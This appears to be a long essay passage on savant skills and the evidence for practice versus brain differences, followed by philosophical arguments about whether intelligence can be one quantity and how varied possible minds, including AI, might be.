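Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that savant calendar calculators use the calendar's regularities rather than some other method, such as memorising every date. They name the weekday of 1 November faster just after answering for 1 March, which falls on the same weekday, than after 1 September, which doesn't. Someone who had memorised each date separately would gain nothing from the first question. Richard Cowan and Chris Frith (2009) scanned two savants and found that date questions activated the parietal areas used in mental arithmetic, with more activation for more distant years. This also suggests calculation, but the evidence is weak, partly because one of the two moved his head too much for his arithmetic scan to be usable.

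### Teaching the calendar to beginners

Hughes and colleagues taught part of calendar calculation to 58 people online, including savants. None of the savants said they were already calendar calculators, and the groups were equally good at adding two-digit numbers. The training took about 35 minutes and covered only dates in 2015. Participants learned, for example, that January and October start on the same weekday, and that the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month always fall on the same weekday. They then answered 40 questions, half of which were easier because the answer was the same as for the previous question.

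| Group | People | Correct answers | Seconds per harder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic savants | 13 | 74% | 17.8 |
| Other autistic people | 10 | 58% | 12.1 |
| Controls | 35 | 77% | 12.1 |

Guessing would give 14 per cent. The controls' score shows how easy the basics are. The savants did no better, as one would expect if savant skills come from practice, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The savants were much slower, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to careful checking, in line with their questionnaire result about getting things "just right". The savants may also have found the questions harder.

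This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that savants' brains are different. With 13 savants, the study could have detected only a large advantage. The tutorials also gave everyone the rules, so the study didn't test whether savants are better at finding them, as a rival theory suggests. That theory, Laurent Mottron's *veridical mapping*, holds that autistic people are unusually good at detecting regularities within and between systems, such as dates and weekdays. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* describes savants who learn the rules from a few calendars without being able to state them. They can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as fast as they can name the weekday of a given date.

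Even that reverse skill follows a simple rule. Those years come at gaps of 6, 5, 6 and 11 (2013, 2019, 2024, 2030, 2041), but somebody has to notice the gaps. A fairer test of Mottron's theory would give people calendars without teaching them any rules and see who discovers the rules.

A practice theory also has to explain why savants practise so much. Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggested that less interest in other people frees up time, but the questionnaires of Hughes and colleagues gave this little support. They gave more support to the suggestion by Julia Simner and colleagues that savants have an obsessive urge to rehearse, but other studies have had mixed results. Bennett and Pamela Heaton found that savant children scored higher than other autistic children on obsessions and special interests, mainly because of one question about becoming absorbed in a topic. Howlin's team found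 no difference, but they used only five questions, which also covered other traits.

### Training an ordinary memory

The most thorough training experiment had one participant, Steve Faloon, a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate with an average memory for digits. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase read him digits at one a second, adding a digit whenever he succeeded and removing two whenever he failed. Ericsson's own account, *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* in Nautilus, describes how Faloon got stuck at eight or nine digits in the first four sessions and thought he had reached his limit, then managed 11 in the fifth. He reached 20 by session 60, about 40 after 100 sessions and finally 82, after more than 200. The 1980 paper by Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reports 79 digits after 230 hours.

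Faloon was a keen runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times. He heard 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. He then arranged the groups into larger groups. When the experimenters switched to consonants, he could repeat only about six, so his short-term memory as a whole had not grown. He had acquired one narrow skill, as many savants do. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two other people with average memory spans, aged 19 and 23, learned to reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits after instruction based on Chase and Ericsson's theory.

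In *Mnemonic training reshapes brain networks to support superior memory* (2017), Dresler, Shirer and colleagues used larger groups and a control condition. They recruited 23 of the world's 50 best memory competitors. Seventeen of them studied a list of 72 words and 20 minutes later recalled nearly 71 on average, against about 40 for untrained controls. The researchers then divided 51 other people, all beginners, into three groups. One group practised the *method of loci*, Shereshevsky's technique of placing images along a familiar route, for half an hour a day over six weeks. Another group trained working memory, and the third did no training.

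The group that learned the method of loci recalled about 27 words at the start and almost as many as the competitors by the end. They did about as well four months later, according to Goldman's *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say*. The other groups did not improve in this way.

Brain scans taken before the training showed that the competitors differed from other people in how activity in 71 regions rose and fell together. After six weeks, the beginners who had learned the method of loci had patterns more like the competitors', and those whose patterns changed most in that direction improved most. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, a review, also lists structural changes in grey and white matter associated with such training. So an unusual scan of a savant's brain doesn't show that the difference came before the skill.

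These experiments show what practice can do, but they don't establish which methods savants used. The timing of an answer can sometimes help with that. Daniel Tammet has recited the decimals of 13 divided by 97. Every such fraction over 97 repeats the same 96 digits from a different starting point, so a person could memorise them once and use them for all. Ronald Doerfler reasoned that someone reciting memorised chunks would slow down where the chunks join, and he found such slowing in Tammet's recitation, according to *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism*.

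### Three theories of a different mind

Most people look for the overall meaning of what they see or hear, and lose some of the detail. In 1989 Uta Frith proposed that autistic people do this less, which she called *weak central coherence*. Amitta Shah and Frith (1993) tested the idea with block-design puzzles, which are hard partly because one has to break up the whole pattern mentally to see which block goes where. When Shah and Frith showed patterns already divided into blocks, people without autism improved a lot. Autistic people improved less, and most of their advantage over the others disappeared. This suggests that they had already been dividing up the whole patterns in their heads.

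Kate Plaisted, John Swettenham and Liz Rees (1999) showed children large letters made up of small ones. Autistic children recognised the large letters well when they knew which size to look for, and tended to miss them only when the target could be either size. Happé and Frith revised the theory in 2006 to describe a preference for detail rather than an inability to see the whole.

In Mottron's theory of *enhanced perceptual functioning*, the difference lies in perception itself. He argues that autistic people discriminate simple sights and sounds better and rely more on perception when they think. Heaton, Beate Hermelin and Linda Pring (1998) taught children without musical training to associate single notes with pictures of animals. Autistic children remembered the pairings better than the other children, but had no such advantage with speech sounds. Musical practice can't easily explain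 the difference, since none of the children had any training. The study is probably the best evidence that some autistic people begin with an advantage relevant to a savant skill.

It is less clear whether savants process detail better than other autistic people. In questionnaires by Hughes and colleagues, savants did not report a stronger preference for detail. Pring and colleagues did find that savants processed detail better, but they used an active task, and a questionnaire may not detect this advantage.

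Simon Baron-Cohen explains savant skills by *hyper-systemising*, a strong drive to find rules of the form "if p, then q", which would suit someone learning calendars or arithmetic. He traced this drive to attention to detail, and attention to detail to unusually sharp senses. Experiments did not support the last link. In 2009 he and colleagues reported that autistic people could see from 20 feet what others could see only from seven, which would put them close to birds of prey. Michael Bach and Steven Dakin pointed out problems with how the team had used the vision test. The two groups then ran a better test together, published in 2011, and found no difference in sharpness of vision. People could still have a strong drive to find rules without sharp eyesight, so the rest of the theory may be right. However, the savants had high systemising scores but no initial advantage in the calendar lesson,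 where the rules had exactly the "if p, then q" form.

### Skills that appear after brain damage

If skills appear after brain damage in people who never practised them, practice can't fully explain them. *Creative therapy in health and disease* estimates that about one savant in ten acquired their skill from a stroke, dementia or head injury. The best-studied cases are people with *frontotemporal dementia*, a group of diseases that gradually destroy the frontal and temporal lobes and impair behaviour or language. For *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* (1998), Bruce Miller and colleagues interviewed 69 patients about their visual abilities and found that five had become artists early in the disease. In four of the five, the damage was mainly at the front of the temporal lobes.

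In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2023), Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed the records of 689 patients and found new or changed artistic activity in 17, or 2.5 per cent. That is lower than Miller's 7 per cent, perhaps because doctors' notes don't always mention a patient's hobbies. Of the 17, two were already artists and changed their style, seven had some earlier interest in art, and eight, or about one in 86 of the 689, had none.

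Some healthy people also take up painting in their sixties, so the disease may not explain all eight cases. But it probably plays some part, since the rate was higher (8 of 120) among patients with the form of the disease that destroys knowledge of what words mean.

Friedberg and colleagues propose that the damaged areas normally suppress visual areas at the back of the brain. In scans of healthy people, activity in the areas the patients had lost tended to fall when activity in one visual region rose. This was true for the damaged areas of all 17 patients with new artistic activity, but also for those of 45 of 51 similar patients who had not taken up art, and a direct comparison found no difference between the groups. Losing this suppression may therefore be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why so few patients become artists. The researchers suggest that a patient may also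 need latent talent or encouraging surroundings.

These cases don't rule out practice either. Friedberg says in *The Dementia Spurring People to Paint* that the patients make art "for many hours a day". In *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, Didic describes a patient for whom art became a way to communicate. The disease may change how much people want to paint as well as how well they can. The quality of the pictures is also hard to assess because, as *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* points out, reports of new skill in neurological patients usually depend on subjective judgements of the work. Two of Friedberg's patients sculpted animals that lacked the features of any particular species, whereas the autistic artist Stephen Wiltshire draws detailed cityscapes from memory.

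Head injuries provide weaker evidence. Kunadia, Aughtman and colleagues (2021), in *Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury*, describe one person who took up painting, music, cooking, philosophy and performing after an injury to the frontal and temporal lobes. In the cases in *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes*, new abilities appeared months or years after the injury, so the patients had time to practise. One of these patients reported becoming clairvoyant, which is a reason not to rely on patients' own accounts of their new abilities.

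### Magnetic stimulation

Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, argues that everyone has savant skills but can't normally use them. To recognise a face, for instance, the brain first has to process its lines and shading, but we are aware only of the face. He thinks savants have "privileged access" to this earlier information. As evidence, he cites the recurrence of the same few skills in savants across cultures, and the fact that some people have acquired them suddenly after illness or injury.

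Snyder and colleagues tested this by trying to induce the skills with repetitive *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull to temporarily reduce activity in a small area of the brain. They targeted the left temporal lobe, near the area involved in the dementia cases.

- They asked 11 male students to draw animals and faces from memory. After 15 minutes of stimulation, the drawing style of four changed markedly. Two of the four also got better at spotting a repeated word in a familiar proverb. According to *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003), eight of the 11 also had placebo stimulation.
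- They showed 12 people between 50 and 150 dots for a second and a half and asked how many there were. Ten guessed better just after stimulation, and eight of those ten got worse again an hour later.
- They gave 14 people a test that tends to produce false memories of words. After stimulation, people had 36 per cent fewer false memories and remembered the real words as well as before.

The dot experiment is the most impressive. Each person guessed before, just after and an hour after real stimulation, and at the same three points with a placebo. The probability that someone would, by chance, do best just after the real stimulation but not just after the placebo is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2 in 9. At least eight of 12 people would do so by chance in about one in 800 experiments. But a small study can produce an unlikely result for many reasons, including how the researchers chose to analyse it. Snyder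 calls the evidence preliminary and asks for independent replication.

These experiments have replicated poorly. Young, Ridding and Morrell (2004), in *Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain*, gave 17 people magnetic stimulation and tested them on skills including drawing, memory, arithmetic and calendar calculation. Five improved somewhat, but most of the results were not statistically significant, and a follow-up found no effect. Even the positive results, such as a changed drawing style or a better guess at a number of dots, are modest and fall short of savant skills.

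Snyder's theory also fits some skills much better than others. The visual system may well contain information that would help us draw a face. But nobody's brain contains the weekday of 4 July 1976 until they have learned something about calendars, so calendar calculation can't consist of reading off information that was already there.

### Which explanation fits which skill

Practice explains most of what we know about calendar calculation. The rules are simple, ordinary people learn the basics in half an hour, and people without a disability have mastered the whole skill. Savant calculators may be unusual mainly in wanting to do it. They may also be better at discovering the rules on their own, but nobody has tested this properly.

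The different-brain explanation works better for absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Untrained autistic children have some advantage with single notes. But Snyder's claim that absolute pitch cannot be learned is too strong. In 2025 Yetta Wong and colleagues reported that two of 12 adult musicians could name all 12 notes quickly and accurately after eight weeks of training. Practice helps, but most adults who try will probably not get that far, so a person's starting point seems to matter a good deal.

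Drawing well probably takes both an eye for parts and practice. Pring, Hermelin and Lisa Heavey (1995) found that people with a gift for drawing were better at block-design puzzles whether or not they were autistic, so an eye for parts seems to help artists in general. Art students also learn to draw realistically through instruction and practice. The dementia cases suggest that brain changes can lead someone to start drawing, but they offer little evidence about what it takes to draw like Wiltshire.

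Verbatim memory is the hardest to judge. Practice can produce an enormous memory for digits or lists of words. Lu Chao, the reciter of pi, had learned an image for each pair of digits from 00 to 99 and made up stories from the images, according to *Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2015). All these techniques work by giving meaning to material that has none, but Down's patient who recited Gibbon seems to have relied very little on meaning. None of the training studies taught anyone to remember whole books after one quick reading. If Kim Peek really could do that, the kinds of practice psychologists have tested don't explain it.

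## Theoretical arguments on whether intelligence can be a single quantity

If intelligence means achieving many goals in many environments, evidence from human tests and cases can't settle step 2 of the argument from savants to AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that, on this definition, any way of reducing a system's performance to a single number is arbitrary. If they are right, step 2 holds no matter how strongly human test scores correlate.

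### The argument against a single score

To express intelligence in this broad sense as one number, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, we would have to do four things:

1. Sort all goals and environments into types of task.
2. Decide how much each type counts.
3. Measure how well a system does at each type.
4. Combine the results, perhaps with a rule that success elsewhere can't make up for complete failure at something important.

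Measurement is the only part of scoring a system's intelligence that is a matter of fact. The rest requires choices, and on this view there are so many possible goals and environments that no set of choices is privileged. If one scheme gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about equally plausible scheme will give it a very different number.

Two tasks are enough to show the problem with treating intelligence as a single quantity. If agent A scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.2 on the second, and agent B scores 0.5 on both, neither agent is better at both tasks.

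| Way of combining the scores | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| Average with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.50 | B |
| Square root of the product | 0.42 | 0.50 | B |

Under a weighted average, A leads whenever the first task has more than 3/7 of the weight. The method in the last row treats the tasks equally but penalises a very low score, and this penalty alone puts B ahead.

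We could set the weights according to which tasks humans care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this would only measure how well a system suits our way of life. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or hover in place while dodging a ball, and our plans would fail almost anywhere in the universe except the surface of the Earth. This is a good objection to calling such a score intelligence in general, but an employer choosing between two systems could still use one, because they have particular tasks in mind and can weight them by their value.

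### Rankings that do not depend on the weights

Another agent, C, scores 0.9 and 0.6. C beats B on both tasks, so it has the higher average whatever the weights. One agent *dominates* another when it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. We can then rank the two without agreeing on how much each task matters.

How often this happens depends on how abilities correlate. Suppose two random people take the ten tests from the earlier example, which all correlate at 0.5. The chance that one of them beats the other on all ten is 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would be 1 in 512. The positive correlation among human tests therefore makes safe rankings much more common, though most pairs still have none. With 100 such tests, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

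A ranking can also hold despite disagreement about the weights when neither agent dominates. If everyone gives the first task at least half the weight, A outranks B whatever the exact figure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on something like this when they grant that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. The choice of weights matters most when two agents have very different profiles and neither is far ahead overall.

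### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to avoid choosing weights arbitrarily is a formula that the AI researchers Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed many existing definitions into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins it is best to guess one every time, but an intelligent player will notice if the coins are biased and change strategy. The agent's universal intelligence is

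Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It includes the goal, because it determines the rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
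- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula (2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48) also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

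The formula ranks some agents as one would expect. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would rank, but they suggest that we might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

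*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. Even if the razor is a good guide to what we should believe, it doesn't follow that simple environments matter more. The formula gives a trivial puzzle far more weight than running a hospital, which would take an enormous program to describe.

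The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. But it is a smaller problem for the idea of a single quantity, because a quantity can exist even if we can only estimate it.

### How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

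More seriously, K depends on the reference machine. A machine with a built-in command for chess could describe chess in a few bits, while another might need thousands. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, the length of a program that translates from the old machine to the new one. But the formula uses description length as an exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change the relative weights of two environments by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change as a result. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple, but they did not prove this.

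Eight years later, Hutter and a colleague showed how bad the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then constructed a different set of weights on which it does terribly:

1. Find out what AIXI does first. Suppose it moves left.
2. Define an environment that gives no reward ever again to an agent that starts by moving left, and the maximum reward for ever to an agent that starts in any other way.
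3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight and leaves 1 per cent for all the others.

AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99, however unintelligent it is otherwise. Leike and Hutter also proved that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

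Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their examples are unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose such a machine. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could require it to have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines mathematically, based on how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution.

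These results support Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because even weights derived from the theory of computation depend on someone's choice. But they don't show that all choices are equally good. A machine that puts 99 per cent of the weight on one opening move is like an IQ test with a single question, and its existence is little evidence of how much the results of sensible tests would differ.

Leike and Hutter also show that no agent dominates any other over the whole set of environments a computer could simulate. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment leads both to that point and then rewards only the one that is usually worse. One agent can therefore be at least as good as another in every environment only if we first restrict the set of environments.

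This limit need not matter in practice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a universal agent like AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of the Earth. A self-driving car does better on our roads because its designers built in that knowledge, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

### Tooby's iron law

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) proposed in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that intelligence can't be one quantity because "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He reasoned that brains and computers are tiny compared with the world, so they can cope only by ignoring nearly all of it. A program that tracks moving objects works because it is built on the assumption that the world contains solid things, which is useless for reading facial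 expressions. He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover.

Tooby's essay is short and presents no experiments, so his "law" is a hypothesis. Taken literally, it is too strong. Learning arithmetic doesn't make anyone worse at physics, and the positive correlation among test scores also counts against it. That correlation is compatible with a more modest version, in which each specialised program in the brain has its limits but some people have better programs overall.

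Even if the law is true of every program, it doesn't limit a whole mind in the same way. Tooby himself explains that evolution made humans broadly capable by bundling many specialised programs, which he calls "idiot savants". The bundle can do more than any of its parts, and its areas of incompetence shrink as it grows, though he thinks they never disappear. The engineering problem is to run the right program at the right time and to translate between programs that store information differently. Programs can also conflict, as Tooby found halfway up a cliff, when he was terrified of falling but needed to keep climbing to reach safety.

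### The no-free-lunch theorems

Unlike Tooby, some other critics of general intelligence cite mathematical support, namely the *no-free-lunch theorems* that David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. According to these theorems, every method of learning or searching does equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a learner sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences, because each of the eight possible beginnings has two possible endings. Whatever the learner predicts after a given beginning, it will be right for one ending and wrong for the other, so every learner is right about exactly 8 of the 16 sequences. A learner that expects the third digit to repeat does no better than one that expects it to change, or one that guesses.

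The example works only because it counts all 16 sequences equally, as if someone had produced the digits by tossing a fair coin. The past then contains no information about the future, so there is nothing to learn. If each digit instead has a 90 per cent chance of matching the one before, a learner that always predicts repetition will be right 90 per cent of the time, and one that always predicts change only 10 per cent. Our world is full of such regularities. Objects persist, similar causes tend to have similar effects, and people who spoke English yesterday will probably speak it today. A learner that exploits these regularities can be good at a very wide range of real problems, even though it would do badly in some hypothetical worlds.

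Legg and Hutter make essentially this reply, since their formula doesn't weight all environments equally. They concede that another theorem might limit how intelligent a computable agent could be, but say they know of none.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) combine the theorems with the argument that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has practically none left for each. They expect a system that can both predict protein structures and fold laundry to be worse at predicting protein structures than a specialist. They argue that humans seem general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a computer.

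The argument about resources works for infinitely many unrelated tasks, but the tasks people care about are finite in number and overlap a great deal. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. A specialist may still beat a generalist of the same size, but a generalist can beat people without beating the best specialist in every field, and it could also use the specialist as a tool.

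### Definitions that keep a general notion

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defended general intelligence against LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he regards brains as extremely general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of any of these. That seems a fair objection, because with unlimited resources even a hopelessly slow learner could learn everything a quick one could.

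The AI researcher François Chollet makes speed of learning central. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a certain range of tasks, taking three things into account:

- *priors*, or what the system knew from the start;
- *experience*, or how much practice and data it has had;
- *generalisation difficulty*, or how far the new tasks differ from those it has already met.

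If two systems reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided it did not start with more knowledge of chess. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives fast learners higher scores, but it does not account for the source of an agent's success. They say that an agent consulting a gigantic table of ready-made answers could score as highly as one with a clever algorithm. Under Chollet's definition, the table would count as prior knowledge and earn no credit.

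The savant Christopher's knowledge of so many languages shows great skill, but we would need to know how many hours of study it took him before we could call it great intelligence by Chollet's definition.

Chollet limits his definition to a specified range of tasks, and he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues consider limited generality a contradiction in terms, although "general" often means broad rather than unlimited, as in "general practitioner". But Chollet's definition leaves open how to weight the tasks. If one system learns languages quickly and mathematics slowly, and another does the opposite, we still have to decide which subject matters more.

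*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes giving up the word "intelligence" and measuring generality, defined as average performance over a specified distribution of tasks. Because an average doesn't show whether a system fails only at the hardest tasks or only at trivial ones, the paper also proposes measuring how success falls as tasks get harder. This approach is an improvement because it makes the choice of tasks explicit, but someone still has to choose them. The second measurement also requires a scale of difficulty, and what is hard for a person may be easy for a machine.

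### Strange intelligence and the possibility of superintelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would compare how alike two minds are instead of ranking them. An intelligence is *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. A *strange* intelligence has an unfamiliar pattern of successes and errors. Dogs are fairly familiar to us and octopuses less so. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

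Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the example of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier give an absurd label, and some critics conclude that it never understood anything. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the classifiers' mistakes to the optical illusions that fool humans, and argue that one ridiculous error doesn't show that a system lacks general ability. Someone who believes in a single scale could accept this too, because a general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities.

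The idea of superintelligence can make sense even if intelligence is not a single quantity, because the usual definitions don't depend on a single score. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions describe something close to dominance over a limited set of tasks, and in that case we can rank agents without agreeing on how to weight the tasks.

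Suppose humans score 0.5 on each of two tasks. An AI system starts at 0.7 and 0.1, improves to 0.9 and 0.3, and ends at 1.0 and 0.6. It is now better than humans at both, but it never had a humanlike profile. Anyone waiting for a humanlike stage as a warning would have had no warning. Even Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject the idea of general intelligence, want AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

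Chilson and Schwitzgebel think systems with a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities are much likelier than superintelligence, though they don't claim superintelligence is impossible. They argue that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture. That difference is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but it doesn't show that any particular human advantage will last. Chess computers, for example, overtook grandmasters despite working very differently from them.

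The number of dimensions affects how likely superintelligence is. Suppose there are 20 domains and AI has a 90 per cent chance of surpassing people in each by some date. If the domains are independent, the chance that AI surpasses people in all 20 is 12 per cent. If the same advances drive progress in all of them, the chance could be close to 90 per cent.

Surpassing people at every intellectual task would also not be the same as having power over them. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this conclusion because it compares agents in the same environments, so other people would have to be put in Stalin's position. But Patel is right that power depends largely on authority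 and on getting others to cooperate, which a test of individual ability doesn't measure.

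## Theoretical arguments from human variation to the space of possible minds

If no single number can rank all minds, we could try to map them instead, as the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan explains that this space includes every animal on Earth, extraterrestrial life, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and any AI that someone might build.

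Step 3 of the argument from savants to AI is the claim that the space of possible minds contains many more kinds of mind than ours. Human variation can support this claim only if the differences between people are evidence about parts of the space where there are no people.

### Sloman's two levels

Sloman preferred to compare systems at two levels rather than divide the world into things that have minds and things that don't. Yampolskiy (2014) summarises these levels in *The Universe of Minds*. At the descriptive level, researchers survey what different systems can do. At the exploratory level, they try to explain those abilities by how each system works inside. Sloman thought of the inner workings as *virtual machines*, patterns of processing that can run on different hardware, as the same word processor runs on different computers.

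Sloman also denied that minds form a smooth continuum, because some differences in design are all-or-nothing. For instance, an animal that can imagine the result of an action before trying it has a whole group of abilities that other animals lack.

Nearly all the evidence about savants is at the descriptive level. The dispute over Christopher's gift for languages showed that very different designs can produce the same profile, so an unusual profile is only indirect evidence of an unusual design.

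Yampolskiy also quotes a proposal by Ivan Havel to give every conceivable ability its own axis. A cognitive profile is then a point, and we can measure the distance between two profiles. But that distance depends on which abilities we include and how we scale them, so we still have the problem of choosing weights. For example, Kim Peek would be much farther from other people on a map with ten axes for kinds of memory and one for everything else than on a map with one axis for memory and ten for other abilities.

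Counting the possible minds doesn't tell us how varied they are either. Yampolskiy proves there are infinitely many by imagining a mind with a favourite number, copying it, and adding one to the copy's favourite number, over and over. The proof works if a single fact is enough to make two minds different. But these minds would be practically identical, and step 3 requires minds that differ in their abilities or wants.

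### Shanahan's map

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) draws a map with two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick is at the bottom left because it has neither. Bees, octopuses and cats have bodies, as we do, and share our biological heritage. Language models are harder to place because their use of language is very human-like, but Shanahan considers them more exotic than a bee in other ways. For example, an operator can pause a language model between two words for a week without changing what it writes next, whereas nobody can pause a mouse running from a cat.

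Shanahan puts language models at the edge of what he calls the *void of inscrutability*, the region of the map for things that are highly conscious but not at all like us. He thinks this region is empty because, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that words like "conscious" get their meaning from how people use them about one another in a shared world. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) imagines that astronauts find a featureless white cube on the Moon. If scientists discovered an agent moving around in a simulated world inside the cube, and found a way to enter that world, they could get to know the agent and begin to discuss whether it was conscious. If its behaviour stayed completely unintelligible, Shanahan thinks the word "conscious" wouldn't apply.

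Many philosophers would disagree, because they think a thing is either conscious or not, even if no one can tell which. On their view, the void could be full of minds. So its emptiness on the map follows from Shanahan's view of language and is not independent evidence about which minds are possible.

Shanahan calls the diagram philosophically problematic and its purpose "purely rhetorical". It is also of limited use for comparing abilities, since neither axis measures them. A prodigious savant and an accountant would be in about the same place. Shanahan has also suggested that aspects of consciousness that occur together in people could occur separately in an AI, which might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. That would be a dissociation like those in neuropsychology, but studies of savants can't show whether it is possible, because they measure skills, not consciousness.

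### Yudkowsky's argument from genes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, used a different map in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). On it, all humans fit into "a tiny little dot". Around the dot is a larger region of minds more capable than ours but still recognisably people, then a larger one of whatever such people might turn into, and then everything else. He concludes that "AI" does not name a natural group, and that two AI systems might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

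His reason for making the human dot so small comes from genetics. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that everyone must have nearly the same mental machinery, because complex machinery can't evolve in only part of a sexually reproducing species. The argument goes like this:

1. A complex adaptation, such as an eye, needs many genes that work together.
2. Evolution has to assemble it one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only to those who have gene A, natural selection will hardly favour B until A is common.
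3. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and each is present in 10 per cent of people, independently of the others. The chance that someone has all six is 0.1 multiplied by itself six times, or one in a million.
4. The six genes therefore almost never produce their joint benefit, and selection does not spread them.
5. So by the time an adaptation has many interdependent parts, nearly everyone has it.

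Sexual reproduction adds to the difficulty. A parent with one copy of each of the six genes has a one in two chance of passing on each gene, so if the genes are inherited independently, only one child in 64 gets all six from that parent. Even if half of all people had each gene, only one person in 64 would have the complete set.

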